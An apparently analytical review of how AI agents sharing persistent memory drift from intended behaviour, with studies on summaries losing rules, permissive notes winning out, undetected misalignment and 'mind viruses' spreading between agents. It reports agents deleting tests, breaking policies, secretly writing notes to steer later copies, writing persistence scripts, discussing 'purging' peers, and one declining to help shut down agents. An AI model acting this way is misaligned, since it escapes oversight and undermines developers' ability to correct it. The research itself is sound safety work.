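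These rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers refined the scenarios over several rounds to produce as much drift as possible. Each scenario also involved a single tool call, and the memories described a user rather than the agents' own conclusions. The study shows that a habit can carry over to tasks where it is inappropriate. It doesn't establish a change of values, because it didn't test whether the habit persists after the reason for it is gone or whether copies protect it.

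### Hard cases

Suppose a saved release procedure turns off a security scan, which the company forbids. Every copy that follows the procedure breaks the rule, and $D$ will be high in any test situation about releases. But if the copies switch to a clean procedure as soon as they have one, and leave scans on in other work, they have only learned a bad method. It would look more like a value if they began to write similar shortcuts into new procedures for other jobs.

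A note saying that nobody enforces a certain rule changes what the copies believe. If they then break the rule, the note may only have triggered a disposition left by training, like the false note that monitoring has ended. More innocently, the copies may have assumed that management had quietly dropped the rule, as employees often do when a rule isn't enforced. Telling the copies that the company still wants people to follow the rule, but won't check, would distinguish the two explanations.

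A forged policy document exploits an agent's disposition to follow company policy, which the developer wants it to have. Copies that obey the document may do great harm without any change in their values, and they should stop once they learn of the forgery. But if the forgery goes unnoticed for a month, copies may write dozens of notes and procedures that follow the policy without mentioning it. Later copies will then keep following these after the document is deleted, with no way to tell that they were based on a forged policy.

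An argument that persuades every copy that reads it comes closest to a true change of values. Copies with identical weights will tend to be persuaded together, and models can be quite easy to persuade. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, GPT-5's stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions shifted at a rate of 54.7% after ten rounds of debate, and at 72.7% when the other model used information to persuade it. Its behaviour shifted at a rate of 43.3% under that kind of persuasion. Stated positions moved early, while behaviour kept changing as the conversation went on.

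These shifts took place within a single context, and the study didn't store the arguments for other copies. A researcher could test for a lasting change by saving only the conclusion in shared memory, then showing new copies a decisive flaw in the argument behind it. If they kept acting on the conclusion, the change would no longer depend on that argument, although training had left them open to such arguments.

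### Herd's argument

Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent's goals can effectively change even if nobody tries to change them. He begins with the commercial case for memory, which is that an agent without it is like a skilled worker with severe amnesia, who can follow written instructions but never learns the job. Developers will therefore build agents that store their own conclusions, and a conclusion is only worth storing if it will affect what the agent does later.

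Most stored conclusions help an agent pursue the goals it already has, but some change what those goals apply to. Herd gives the example of a child who realises that meat comes from killing animals and becomes a vegetarian. An agent might conclude that "people" includes some animals or AIs, and store that conclusion. If its training had made it helpful, harmless and honest towards people, it would now apply those values very differently. Herd thinks developers would struggle to prevent this, because the same ability to draw and store conclusions makes the agent useful.

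The child has arguably only learned a fact and cares about animals exactly as before. The agent's case is harder to dismiss this way. No observation can settle whether an AI counts as a person, so nobody can correct the agent's conclusion as they could correct a false note about the tests. The conclusion would also carry over to every task that involves animals or AIs. For the people who rely on the agent, this has the same effect as a change of values.

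Herd also suggests that an agent that reflects on its values and stores its conclusions might gradually make those values more consistent, until they stop changing. He calls this "value crystallization" and thinks it could turn out well or badly, perhaps depending on which conclusions the agent reaches first. This part of his argument is weaker, because a later copy can overwrite a stored conclusion as easily as an earlier copy wrote it, and tidying processes like Anthropic's dreams routinely replace old entries. Values would settle only if copies tended to keep entries that agreed with the rest of the store, and Herd gives no evidence that they do.

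His evidence is anecdotal, as he acknowledges. He mentions ChatGPT conversations in which the model claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and long exchanges between models that ended in radical statements, but he hadn't examined either closely. His notion of memory also includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so only part of his argument concerns memory drift. In April 2025 he knew of no agent that managed its own long-term memory the way he had in mind. GitHub's agents now write notes without being asked, which makes the experiments he called for easier to run on real products.

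### The objection from wiping

Wiping the agent's memory restores its old behaviour by definition, since $D(M_0, M_0) = 0$. This shows that the change was stored in memory, not that nothing about the agent really changed, as a sceptic might say. If a doctor could erase ten years of someone's memories and bring back their earlier opinions, we wouldn't conclude that the person's opinions had never changed.

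Some philosophers would go further and count the store as part of the agent's mind. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes useful facts in a notebook and looks them up when he needs them. They argue that the notebook's contents are already among Otto's beliefs. The Brains Blog's *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* quotes their four conditions for this: Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he can get at it easily, he automatically accepts what he finds there, and the entry is there because he accepted it in the past.

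Shared memory meets some of these conditions. GitHub's agents have their notes available from the start of a session, though they don't automatically accept the ones they can check against the code. Shared memory is least likely to meet the last condition, because the copy that reads a note is usually not the one that wrote it.

Philosophers also dispute the argument, and Brie Gertler calls its claim that beliefs can lie outside the brain the more contentious part. The reply to the sceptic doesn't depend on the argument, because a company that wants to know whether it can trust its copies needs to know how they act with the memory they actually have.

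Memory drift should be easier to undo than a change in the weights, but someone has to notice it first, and a full wipe also destroys the useful notes the memory was meant to keep. Wiping is more valuable as a diagnostic test, much like locking the memory bank in *AI 2027*, because behaviour that persists after a wipe must have another cause, perhaps training or the codebase.

### A copy's values and the collective's

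Unlike Otto, who reads his own notes, a copy may read notes from thousands of others, so it is less obvious whose values have changed when the store changes. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) discusses which part of a language model system, if any, could have beliefs and desires. Candidates include the whole model, a particular piece of hardware, and the model as it runs in one conversation, and the paper adds two based on the character, or persona, that the model adopts. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours an entity tied to the memory thread of a conversation. If values belong to a single conversation, ten thousand copies working on separate tasks are ten thousand agents, even if they read the same notes.

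Beckmann and Butlin consider the single conversation a strong candidate because, at each step, a model draws directly on its internal activity from earlier steps, which holds far more information than the words themselves. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 links to this earlier activity. If vector memory carried some of this activity over to later copies, it would be harder to separate one copy from the next.

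The measure $D$ describes a single copy, so it can be tiny even when the effect on the group is large. Suppose a change in the store raises the chance that a copy leaks a password during a task from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. In a test situation about passwords, $d_s$ would be 0.00009, too small to notice. Over 10,000 independent tasks, the chance of at least one leak rises from about 10% to 63%. This is a good reason to measure the group as well, but it doesn't mean the group has aims of its own.

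*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes the philosopher Christian List's definition of an agent, which could apply to a group. Under this definition, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. A shared store could hold a group's picture of the world and its plans, and the copies could act on them.

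*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) counts a group as an agent if one can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as the rational pursuit of some goal. The goal must help predict the behaviour, because any behaviour is rational for an agent that is indifferent to every outcome.

The researchers simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on pollution levels. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new levels by treating each country as a single agent. Compared with assuming no change, this cut the error by 95% under one voting rule and by 89% when the median vote decided, but raised it by 9% when a randomly chosen citizen decided for everyone. The citizens were equally rational in each case, so whether a country behaved like one agent depended on how it combined their choices.

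For copies of an AI agent, the rules for keeping, merging and retrieving notes might play a similar role. Jørgensen and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a group can't be an agent in this sense if its members' policies never adjust to changes in the rest of the system. Copies with fixed weights and no memory come close to that case, at least from one task to the next, and a shared store of notes would give them a way to adjust. Whether they would then pursue anything as a group is an empirical question. To show that a real collective wants to survive when no single copy does, as in the story of Agent-4, one would have to show that a goal of survival predicts the collective's behaviour better than adding up what the copies do.

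## Gradual drift that no copy intends

A shared store can change how copies act even if every copy is only trying to do its job. Suppose the coding agents' store contains the rule "Ask a person before deleting a failing test." The rule is sensible because a failing test may have found a real bug, and no copy is trying to weaken the rule. But a memory system summarises notes, selects which ones to show and discards others. Each of these steps can slowly turn the rule into permission to delete tests.

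### Summaries that lose the conditions

One week the team lead, Priya, allows an exception, and a copy adds it to the note. The system then rewrites the note three times to save space:

1. "Ask a person before deleting a failing test. Priya says the old checkout tests can go this week, because we're removing that page."
2. "Ask before deleting failing tests, except the old checkout tests (Priya agreed)."
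3. "Priya agreed to delete old tests. Ask about others."
4. "OK to delete old failing tests."

Each version is an acceptable summary of the one before it. The second loses the deadline, the third extends the exception from one page to all old tests, and the fourth drops the requirement to ask. Later summaries can't restore the lost details, because the store no longer contains them.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, measured such losses in agents that worked alone on long programming tasks. Each agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose code it couldn't see. Three rules forbade it to copy the original, go online or build its version around the original. Whenever the context filled up, the agent replaced it with its own summary. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the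 thirtieth 2.65, despite a prompt to include constraints that should persist. Models differed a lot, with Claude Opus 4.6 leaving out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73.

Summaries also dropped prohibitions more often than other instructions. In 44 real coding sessions, the next summary omitted 6% of users' requirements for features, but 36% of their instructions on how to work and 37% of those on what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps the information needed to continue the task, and omits the rules because the task can continue without them.

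Their agents sometimes cheated, but the cheating began before the first summary, so a lost rule can't have started it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that lost rules affect behaviour. Each of nine scenarios gave an agent a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, then a long stretch of harmless work, then a request that would break the rule. Seven models never broke the rules with the full history in context, but broke them in 30% of runs after a single summary. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the rule, and in none when Chen put the rule back.

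The summaries in this study were deliberately short, and longer ones did less damage. Summarising raised violations by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for actions that models tend to refuse anyway, such as destroying a production database. Training therefore protects some limits even when the context no longer mentions them.

Both studies tested what an agent keeps in its own context, not a shared store. But Chen also found that violations depended mostly on which model had written the summary, which is relevant to sharing. GLM-5.1 broke company rules in 7% of runs with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by a DeepSeek model. If one model tidies the notes for ten thousand copies, whatever it leaves out will be missing for all of them.

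A memory system can also widen a permission without a formal summary. *Always-On Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user's preference for fast checkout that gradually becomes permission to buy things without asking. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested for this with OpenClaw, a personal agent that keeps files about its user and its own working habits. They ran everyday conversations with no attacker, then scored the changes in the files for signs that the agent would ask permission less, use more powerful tools or skip checks. Average scores ranged from 3.9 to 6.7 across four models, about the same as when the researchers inserted a malicious instruction into the conversation. This study also covered only one agent's memory, and its score measures what the agent stored, not how often the agent would act on it.

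### Past successes that crowd out the rule

Copies may stop seeing the rule even if it stays in the store unchanged, because many systems search for records that resemble the current task, and some favour records of success.

On Monday a failing test blocks a release. A copy follows the rule by getting Priya's approval, deletes the test and saves a record: "Failing test blocked release. Priya approved deleting it. Release went out." On Thursday another copy has the same problem and searches the store. Monday's record matches its situation better than the general rule does, so the system supplies that record. The copy assumes this is normal here, deletes its own test and saves another record: "Failing test blocked release. Deleted it, as on Monday. Release went out." A month later the five closest matches all end in a deletion, and a copy turns them into a skill: "If a failing test blocks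 a release, delete it." If the store also deletes notes that go unused for 28 days, as GitHub's does, the original rule disappears.

Caution is at a disadvantage in such a system because records of its successes are harder to find. When a copy asks Priya and she tells it to fix the bug, the record describes the fix, and a later search for blocked releases may miss it. Lam and colleagues call the gradual reinforcement of poor working methods "procedural drift".

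Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested how strongly such records affect a model. They used the memory format of AgentNet, a research system that saves past successes and failures and retrieves the relevant ones. For each of 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, they wrote a history in which a shortcut had earned good feedback, then gave the model a new request where the shortcut would do harm. In one medical case, reassurance had earned good feedback, and Gemini 2.5 Pro advised a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models chose the harmful shortcut in more than 60% of cases, and none of the seven models tested did so without the memory.

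The result shows that a few records of success can outweigh the model's usual judgement. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so we can't tell from it how often an agent's own experience would produce them. Telling the models to treat memories as reference material and decide for themselves lowered the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

### Keeping whatever raised the score

A system can also keep several versions of a note and compare their results. Lam and colleagues mention DarwinMem, a research system that improves an agent's memory through "survival of the fittest" without changing the weights. Suppose our company scores each note by how many releases go out on time when copies follow it. Copies try small changes to the wording, and the system keeps a new version if it scores higher than the old one.

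| Version of the note | Releases on time |
|---|---|
| "Ask a person before deleting a failing test." | 70% |
| "Ask before deleting a failing test, but go ahead if nobody replies within an hour." | 78% |
| "If a failing test blocks a release, delete it and tell someone afterwards." | 88% |
| "Delete failing tests that block a release." | 90% |

Some copies will have tried stricter wording too, such as asking two people, but that version delayed releases, so the system discarded it. Only the permissive changes survived. The score didn't count the bugs that reached customers, so nothing in the process favoured the original rule.

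Shao and colleagues observed something similar in a simulated customer service agent, built on Qwen2.5-72B, that handled 100 rounds of requests and stored the outcomes. Every ten rounds they gave it ten test requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. They found in the logs that shortly before, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. Drift through memory can happen in jumps, and a company that tests its agents once a month might miss the start.

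Their largest reported drop in refusals came from a coding agent. SE-Agent, running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through a set of real software problems three times and distilled strategies from its attempts. When the researchers then asked it to write harmful code, it refused 54.4% of requests with those strategies in its context, compared with 99.4% with no memory. The share of successful harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had asked the agent to store anything about harmful requests. But because the comparison was with an empty memory, part of the drop might come from having a lot of text about coding problems in the context, regardless of what that text recommends. A third condition with irrelevant notes would separate the two effects. Neither of these agents shared its memory with another agent.

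Selection of this kind can also act on whole agents. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) simulates AI farmers that each follow a short list of written principles, and farmers with more resources can make more copies of themselves. The paper compares the danger to companies whose rules mention the public good while competition rewards profit and growth. A firm that copies its most productive group of agents, along with their shared memory, would put the same selection pressure on the notes in that memory, even if it never scored any of them.

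### Where the error settles

In all three processes, some updates introduce errors and others correct them. Let $e_t$ be the error after $t$ updates, on a scale from 0, when copies act as intended, to 1. If each update corrects a share $\gamma$ of the existing error and adds a new error $\nu$, then

$$e_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,e_t + \nu.$$

The error stops changing when the correction $\gamma e$ equals the addition $\nu$, so it settles at

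$$e^* = \frac{\nu}{\gamma}.$$

With $\nu = 0.02$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, the error settles at 0.2. If the company corrects half as much, with $\gamma = 0.05$, the error settles at 0.4. If the error starts at zero, after seven updates it is 0.10 in the first case and 0.12 in the second, so a company that updates its store daily and checks it after a week could easily mistake one case for the other.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection*, prove a more careful version for teams of agents with fixed weights that write lessons into a shared memory. They define error as the gap between the best possible performance on a task and the performance the memory allows. They assume that, on average, an update removes at least a share $\gamma$ of the error and adds at most $\nu$. The average error then can't stay above $\nu/\gamma$ in the long run, and they construct a case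 that reaches this limit.

This is only an upper limit, so a team that stores every lesson might end up with no error if bad lessons become rare enough. To prove that some error always remains, Chen and colleagues must also assume that harmful lessons keep adding at least some minimum amount of error. They suggest testing this assumption on records of real agents by checking how the error after each update depends on the error before it.

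The theorem is about performance on a task with a known measure of success. Applying it to memory drift requires treating departures from the developer's intent as the same kind of error, and nobody has measured $\nu$ or $\gamma$ for such departures.

### Screening notes before storage

Chen and colleagues recommend testing each note before storing it. The agents propose a note, and the system measures performance with and without it and stores it only if the measured error falls. Harmful notes then no longer add error, so $\nu$ is effectively zero and the error shrinks towards zero instead of settling at $\nu/\gamma$. The proof assumes that the measured error reaches zero only when the real error does, that the agents keep proposing useful notes, and that accepted notes remove a reasonable share of the remaining error.

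A model that only reads the note can't give this guarantee. For example, following the note "If a payment fails, try again at once" helps when payments fail before the bank receives them, but charges customers twice when they fail afterwards. If everything the agents have written is the same in both cases, a reviewer who sees only that text must make the same decision in both. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a matched pair of cases like this, any gain the reviewer makes in one comes with at least as large a loss in the other. A more capable reviewer doesn't help, because the text lacks the necessary information about the payment system.

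In experiments with small teams of agents, the error was 0.65 with no notes and 0.42 with every note stored. When a model screened the notes by their text, it accepted 34.5% of the harmful ones, and the error fell to 0.28. Testing the notes against the environment instead let through 6.2% of the harmful ones and reduced the error to 0.14. Because some harmful notes still passed, the test didn't match the real goal perfectly.

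They also ran pairs of agents that shared a codebase and a board of notes on 500 real software problems. The pairs solved 58.4% when they stored every note and 72.2% when the system first screened notes with the software's tests. A single agent with the same underlying model and no shared memory solved 70.8% in a separate public run. Unscreened sharing may therefore be worse than no sharing, though the single agent wasn't part of the controlled comparison. This experiment tested a shared store, which the experiments of Shao and colleagues did not, but it used only two agents at a time and measured their skill, not what they pursue.

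For the rule about failing tests, the company could screen notes by counting the bugs that reach customers. It's much less clear how to test a note such as "Shipping quickly matters more than catching every bug", because the company must first decide how many bugs a faster release is worth. Xu and colleagues had models review each change to OpenClaw's files and undo the risky ones. This brought the harm score close to zero, but the reviewers also rejected many harmless changes.

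### Drift that nobody detects

Redwood Research argues that undetected misalignment can accumulate in memory because developers correct only the drift they detect. Repeated correction will eventually leave only drift that looks like acceptable behaviour.

The argument assumes that updates sometimes push copies towards aims the developer would reject, that monitoring misses some of these changes, and that the missed changes last and add up. The same equation shows how much the last assumption matters. Suppose monitoring can detect 0.015 of the 0.02 that each update adds. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the detectable part settles at 0.15. If nothing removes the other 0.005 per update, the undetectable part overtakes the detectable part after about 30 updates and reaches 0.5 after 100.

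But notes also disappear regardless of monitoring, when copies overwrite them or they expire. If 2% of the hidden error vanishes this way at each update, the hidden error settles at $0.005/0.02 = 0.25$. That is still more than the detectable part, but it doesn't grow without limit.

Correcting visible drift raises the hidden share of what remains, which makes the shared memory look healthier than it is. It doesn't increase the amount of hidden drift, which depends on how fast updates produce it and how long it survives. The argument would be much stronger if hidden drift also led copies to write more notes of the same kind, which would be a form of self-reinforcing spread.

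The premise that monitoring misses some changes is easy to accept. The proof about text-only reviewers supports it for notes whose effects depend on facts outside the text, though having such effects isn't the same as being misaligned. The other two premises are more doubtful.

### Is the variation random?

If each update were as likely to make the copies more careful as less careful, most of the changes would cancel. A hundred random steps of 0.005 typically add up to about 0.05, a tenth of the total when they all go the same way. Random variation isn't harmless when a score decides which notes survive, as the table of releases illustrates. Without such selection, this cancelling would be a good reason to expect little drift.

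The experiments suggest that much of the variation is systematic. Summaries lose prohibitions far more often than requirements, and they rarely add new prohibitions. Groups of agents can also drift in a shared direction when they discuss opinions. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), communities of agents discussed political statements over eight rounds. The share of communities that leaned right rose from 75% to 96% with Google's Gemma 3n, from 52% to 67% with Qwen3.5-9B and from 30% to 37% with GPT-4o-mini, while Llama 3.1 8B barely changed. These are small or older models, and the agents read each other's opinions rather than a lasting shared memory.

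The kind of work can also determine the direction of drift. *Does overwork make agents Marxist?* describes an experiment on this that the economist Alex Imas published with Andrew Hall and Jeremy Nguyen in early 2026. Each agent was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. In half the sessions, a manager soon accepted the summary and gave clear feedback. In the other half, the manager rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, the manager's tone and whether poor performers risked replacement. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and afterwards asked each agent for its political views on a scale from 1 to 7.

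After the grinding work, the agents were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system they worked in. The shift was about 2% to 5% of the scale, and was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations. Claude also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions, while the other two models didn't. Pay and the manager's manners made little difference.

In a follow-up with 320 sessions, each agent wrote a short note for "a future instance of yourself" working in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics, but almost all described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised its reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents read these notes and did only the easy version of the work, but those with notes from the grinding sessions still expressed more critical views on average.

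This is close to memory drift, since the weights stayed the same and the change survived into a new context. It's also the clearest case here of drift that nobody intended, because the researchers asked only for the most important things the agent had noticed or learned. But each note went to a successor only once, with no shared store and no second round of rewriting, and Imas calls the follow-up preliminary. The researchers measured the agents' opinions, not their work, and some agents wrote as if they knew they were in a study. Imas thinks the agents were adopting the persona of an overworked employee, which they would have learned from human writing. If so, the notes brought out a disposition left by training, even in agents that had never done the grinding work.

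One kind of work pushed the agents in one direction, which matters for the accumulation argument. If a company gives ten thousand copies the same tedious job, the errors in their notes will probably be too similar to cancel out. But a shift that most copies share is easier to detect, since testing a handful of them would reveal it. Undetected misalignment is therefore most likely to accumulate when each update moves the copies slightly, in the same direction, and on a question that nobody thought to test.

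### Do resets break the chain?

A full reset limits how far drift can go. In the example with a hidden error of 0.005 per update, erasing the store every 20 updates keeps the accumulated error at or below 0.1. A company could lose less of the stored memory by restoring a version it has already tested. But that version must predate the drift, which is difficult to ensure when nobody has detected the drift.

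Closing a session resets much less when the agent leaves notes for later copies. Imas points out that a new context would return an overworked agent to its starting point if it hadn't left a note. Erasing the notes may not be enough either. If copies have followed "OK to delete old failing tests" for a month, later copies will learn from a codebase with few tests. Because the weights and the work stay the same, the drift starts again after the reset, probably in the same direction.

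Agents can recheck old notes instead of erasing them. Chen and colleagues tested this in a game where agents divided a budget among options with unknown limits, and the limits changed halfway through. A system that retested its old memory under the new conditions found the best option in 2.5 rounds on average, while one that kept relying on the old measurement took 7.8. A reviewer that saw only text hadn't noticed the change after 20 rounds.

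The company can keep the original wording of rules that people wrote. Chen's *Governance Decay* describes a method that stores each rule separately and puts it back into the context after every summary. This added about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) similarly recommends that a system may merge preferences and forget past events but must never lose a constraint. Keeping the original wording would have preserved the duty to ask Priya through all four versions of the note. It can't do the same for a habit that the copies developed themselves, because there is no original wording to restore.

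## How a disposition could spread from copy to copy

Gradual drift happens without any copy intending it, but a copy could also deliberately write notes to change what later copies pursue. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research argued in 2025 that such notes could turn a model that almost always behaves well into one whose copies consistently scheme, meaning they hide aims the developer would reject until they can pursue them.

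Mallen's example concerns AI welfare, the idea that AI systems may have interests that people should respect. A copy sometimes dislikes how its developer handles AI welfare and usually responds in a small way, such as by replacing meaningless filler tokens in the company's systems with more pleasant ones. Occasionally, it writes a prominent note in a memory bank that people can't read, to make later copies more inclined to improve AI welfare. It keeps the note secret because it expects the company to object to the cost. The concern might eventually grow into a long-term aim strong enough to make the copies seek power over the company, for instance by corrupting the data that will train future models. Mallen adds that the copies' motives might be justified in this case.

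The general argument has five premises:

1. A few copies come to hold a long-term aim that the developer would reject.
2. This aim gives them a reason to influence later copies.
3. Shared memory gives them the means.
4. Copies that read their notes adopt the aim.
5. The developer corrects the change more slowly than it spreads.

If all five are true, an aim that was too rare to show up in testing could end up in most copies.

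### One task in a million

An obvious objection to premise 1 is that developers test their models before release and would notice such an aim. But a company's copies do far more tasks in use than in testing. Suppose a company runs 200,000 copies, as many as OpenBrain runs of Agent-3 in March in *AI 2027*, and each does 20 tasks a day:

$$200{,}000 \times 20 = 4{,}000{,}000 \text{ tasks a day}.$$

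If copies perform four million tasks a day and one task in a million leads a copy to adopt a particular aim, this happens four times a day on average. A test of 10,000 similar tasks would have only a 1% chance of including such a case.

The tests may also lack the situations in which a model's aims would change. Mallen suggests in Redwood Research's 2026 follow-up, *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, that a model might develop ambitious aims only when it gets an especially ambitious task in the real world, with more computing power within reach and more people to influence. Such a task is difficult to imitate in a test.

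A better objection is that four odd events a day may not reflect an aim. Among four million tasks, a few copies will write almost anything by chance, including complaints about their developer. Most of these copies would drop the matter a few steps later, and a new copy given the same task would probably never raise it. This is a good reason not to call every such event an aim. But for an aim to spread, the first copy only has to hold it long enough to write a persuasive note. After that, whether the aim lasts depends on the copies that read the note.

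### A reason to write to later copies

Redwood Research calls ambitious long-term goals "sticky". A copy whose goal will take months can't achieve it before its own task ends, so it has a reason to get later copies to work on it, while a copy that only wants to finish its current task does not. Long-term goals may therefore spread more than other goals, even if both are equally rare at first.

But a note can also spread because it's useful, and this probably happens faster. Suppose one copy stores a trick for passing tests without fixing the code. The trick helps the next copy immediately, so copies keep using the note and renewing it. A note about an aim for next year gives its readers no immediate benefit, and it competes with the trick for space in the store. On this view, shared memory would spread sloppy work and cheating well before it spread long-term aims.

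Research on current models fits this objection quite well. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* summarises findings that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat because it raises their score, and that recent models also care about raising the scores of their peer agents. A copy of such a model could want to leave the trick for others even if it cared only about scores.

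Mallen replies that companies will probably notice and stop careless misuse of memory, because its effects are visible. That would leave deliberate spread by copies that try to get around the safeguards. Mallen may be right about crude cheating, but a company that tolerates a little sloppiness could let shortcuts spread for a long time. Mallen also assumes that the copies are good at hiding what they do, but present models are not.

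Another reason to expect long-term aims in deployment is that almost nothing a model does during training matters after the task is over, while a copy working on a real codebase can have evidence that the project will continue next month and that other copies will take it over. This makes later copies relevant to its plans, which they weren't in training, but it doesn't give the copy plans that its developer would reject.

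### What the notes can reach

In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) instructed agents to be misaligned. In 71% of undefended runs, the agents passed their goal on through memory to a later agent that acted on it. This supports the premise that memory can carry a goal from one agent to another, but not the premise about where such goals come from, since the agents were told to be misaligned.

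The best objection to this premise is that the memory stores of 2026 are kept separate, so a note written at a bank never reaches the copies at a hospital. People can also read the notes.

Copies are much less isolated from each other inside an AI company that uses its own model for research, which is the case that worries Redwood Research most. Thousands of copies may work on the same code and read the same chat channels, and the company has good reason to show them even more of each other's work. Agents have also set up message boards that nobody planned, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) expresses concern about this.

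### When the spread sustains itself

Whether a disposition spreads or dies out depends on how many new cases each case causes. Epidemiologists call the corresponding number for a disease $R$. For notes in a shared store, it is

$$R = w \times n \times a,$$

where $w$ is the chance that an affected task leaves a note, $n$ is the number of tasks that read the note, and $a$ is the chance that a reader adopts the disposition. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are claims about $w$, $n$ and $a$.

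The following numbers are invented, since nobody has measured them for a real company.

| | Team store | Company-wide store |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an affected task leaves a note | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tasks that read the note | 500 | 2,500 |
| Chance that a reader adopts the disposition | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| $R$ | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| New cases in the fifth round, starting from 100 | 3 | 9,766 |

In the team store, a hundred cases cause fifty more, which cause twenty-five, and so on until the disposition disappears. Copies using the company-wide store are just as easily persuaded and just as likely to write notes, but they read each note in five times as many tasks, and this alone makes the disposition grow. The threshold for growth is 1,000 readers per note, where $R = 1$.

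Even in the company-wide store, most cases do not spread, because 98% of affected tasks leave no note. With these numbers, a single case has about a 1.8% chance of starting a lasting spread. But with four new cases a day, the chance that at least one starts one within a month is about 88%. The copies do 120 million tasks in that month. Only 120 of these are original cases, and only two or three of those leave a note, so the company would have very little to notice before the growth began.

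The model oversimplifies by treating the store like a crowd of people who meet at random. If the system merges similar notes, a hundred notes about AI welfare may become one, which will reach far fewer new readers than the formula implies. But a single note that the system puts in every prompt reaches all the copies at once, so its contents matter more than $R$.

### Mind viruses among test agents

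The best evidence on whether readers adopt an aim comes from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic, its fellowship programme and the Swiss university EPFL. The researchers define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents who adopt it to pass it on. They deliberately created such ideas. They had a model produce many versions, tested how well each spread and revised the best ones.

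In their main set-up, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. They could send each other private messages, and each had its own memory file. One agent had the mind virus in its instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the researchers told the other agents that their context was about to disappear and let them save what mattered to them. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the idea.

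The researchers tried four ideas: the welfare of AI systems, the welfare of whales, the dominance of one country, and the supremacy of AI over people. The two welfare ideas, which were the harmless ones, spread much more easily. AI welfare spread in every model tested except DeepSeek V3.2, which didn't write to its memory, apparently because it lacked the skill. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but never among those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4.

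The ideas also changed what agents did. Claude Haiku agents with the whale idea started to write software for translating whale sounds and planned to contact researchers. Gemini agents with the AI supremacy idea dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos and tried to send commands to the cloud system that hosted them, but in only one of 20 trials. They more often wrote scripts to keep their message on the machine, and quite often discussed converting or "purging" agents that hadn't joined.

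Spread was much weaker when the first agent could contact only one other, which then had to pass the idea on to the rest. To examine longer chains, Papadopoulos and colleagues let agents meet in pairs, with each agent on its own machine. After a meeting, the researchers erased the agents' context, so an idea could survive only in an agent's files. The infected agents then met new ones. Some ideas lasted for all ten steps of the chain.

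A few agents at the end of these chains had changed in ways that went well beyond the original conversation. In a simple case of memory drift, the researchers told one of them that they were about to shut down some outdated AI agents and asked for tips. It replied, "I'm not the right mind to advise you on this," because it had read files about a covenant between AI minds.

Many ideas weakened as they spread, even when the messages carrying them spread just as well as before. A message about the importance of American dominance became one about dependence on a common type of computer system. A message about AI rights lost its position on rights and kept only the request to treat the next mind as real. The agents merged what they received with their existing instructions and restated it in a form they found easier to accept. Versions that included a request to copy the text exactly kept more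 of their content.

The start of Mallen's example is plausible, because models seem ready to adopt aims like improving AI welfare. But the example also requires this aim to grow stronger over time, until copies are willing to seize power for it. None of the five premises implies that it would, and in the experiment, agents usually made an idea milder when they reworded it.

### What raised and lowered adoption

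Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested messages containing a request to perform some action, such as saving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency, and to pass the request on. How often these messages spread depended heavily on where an agent saved them. Each agent could edit a file of standing instructions, which the software placed in its prompt at every start. Agents that had saved the message in this file infected the next agent in 55% of meetings. Agents that had saved it in an ordinary file did so in only 17%, mostly because they didn't bring the subject up again.

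According to the paper's rule of thumb, which matches the model above, an idea tends to spread once an agent meets more than $1/p$ others, where $p$ is the probability that each meeting passes it on. At 55%, two meetings are enough, and at 17%, six are. The company store example assumes that ordinary notes are much less persuasive than messages that researchers have refined over many rounds, so its invented numbers include only a one in 1,000 chance that each reader becomes affected and leaves a note of its own.

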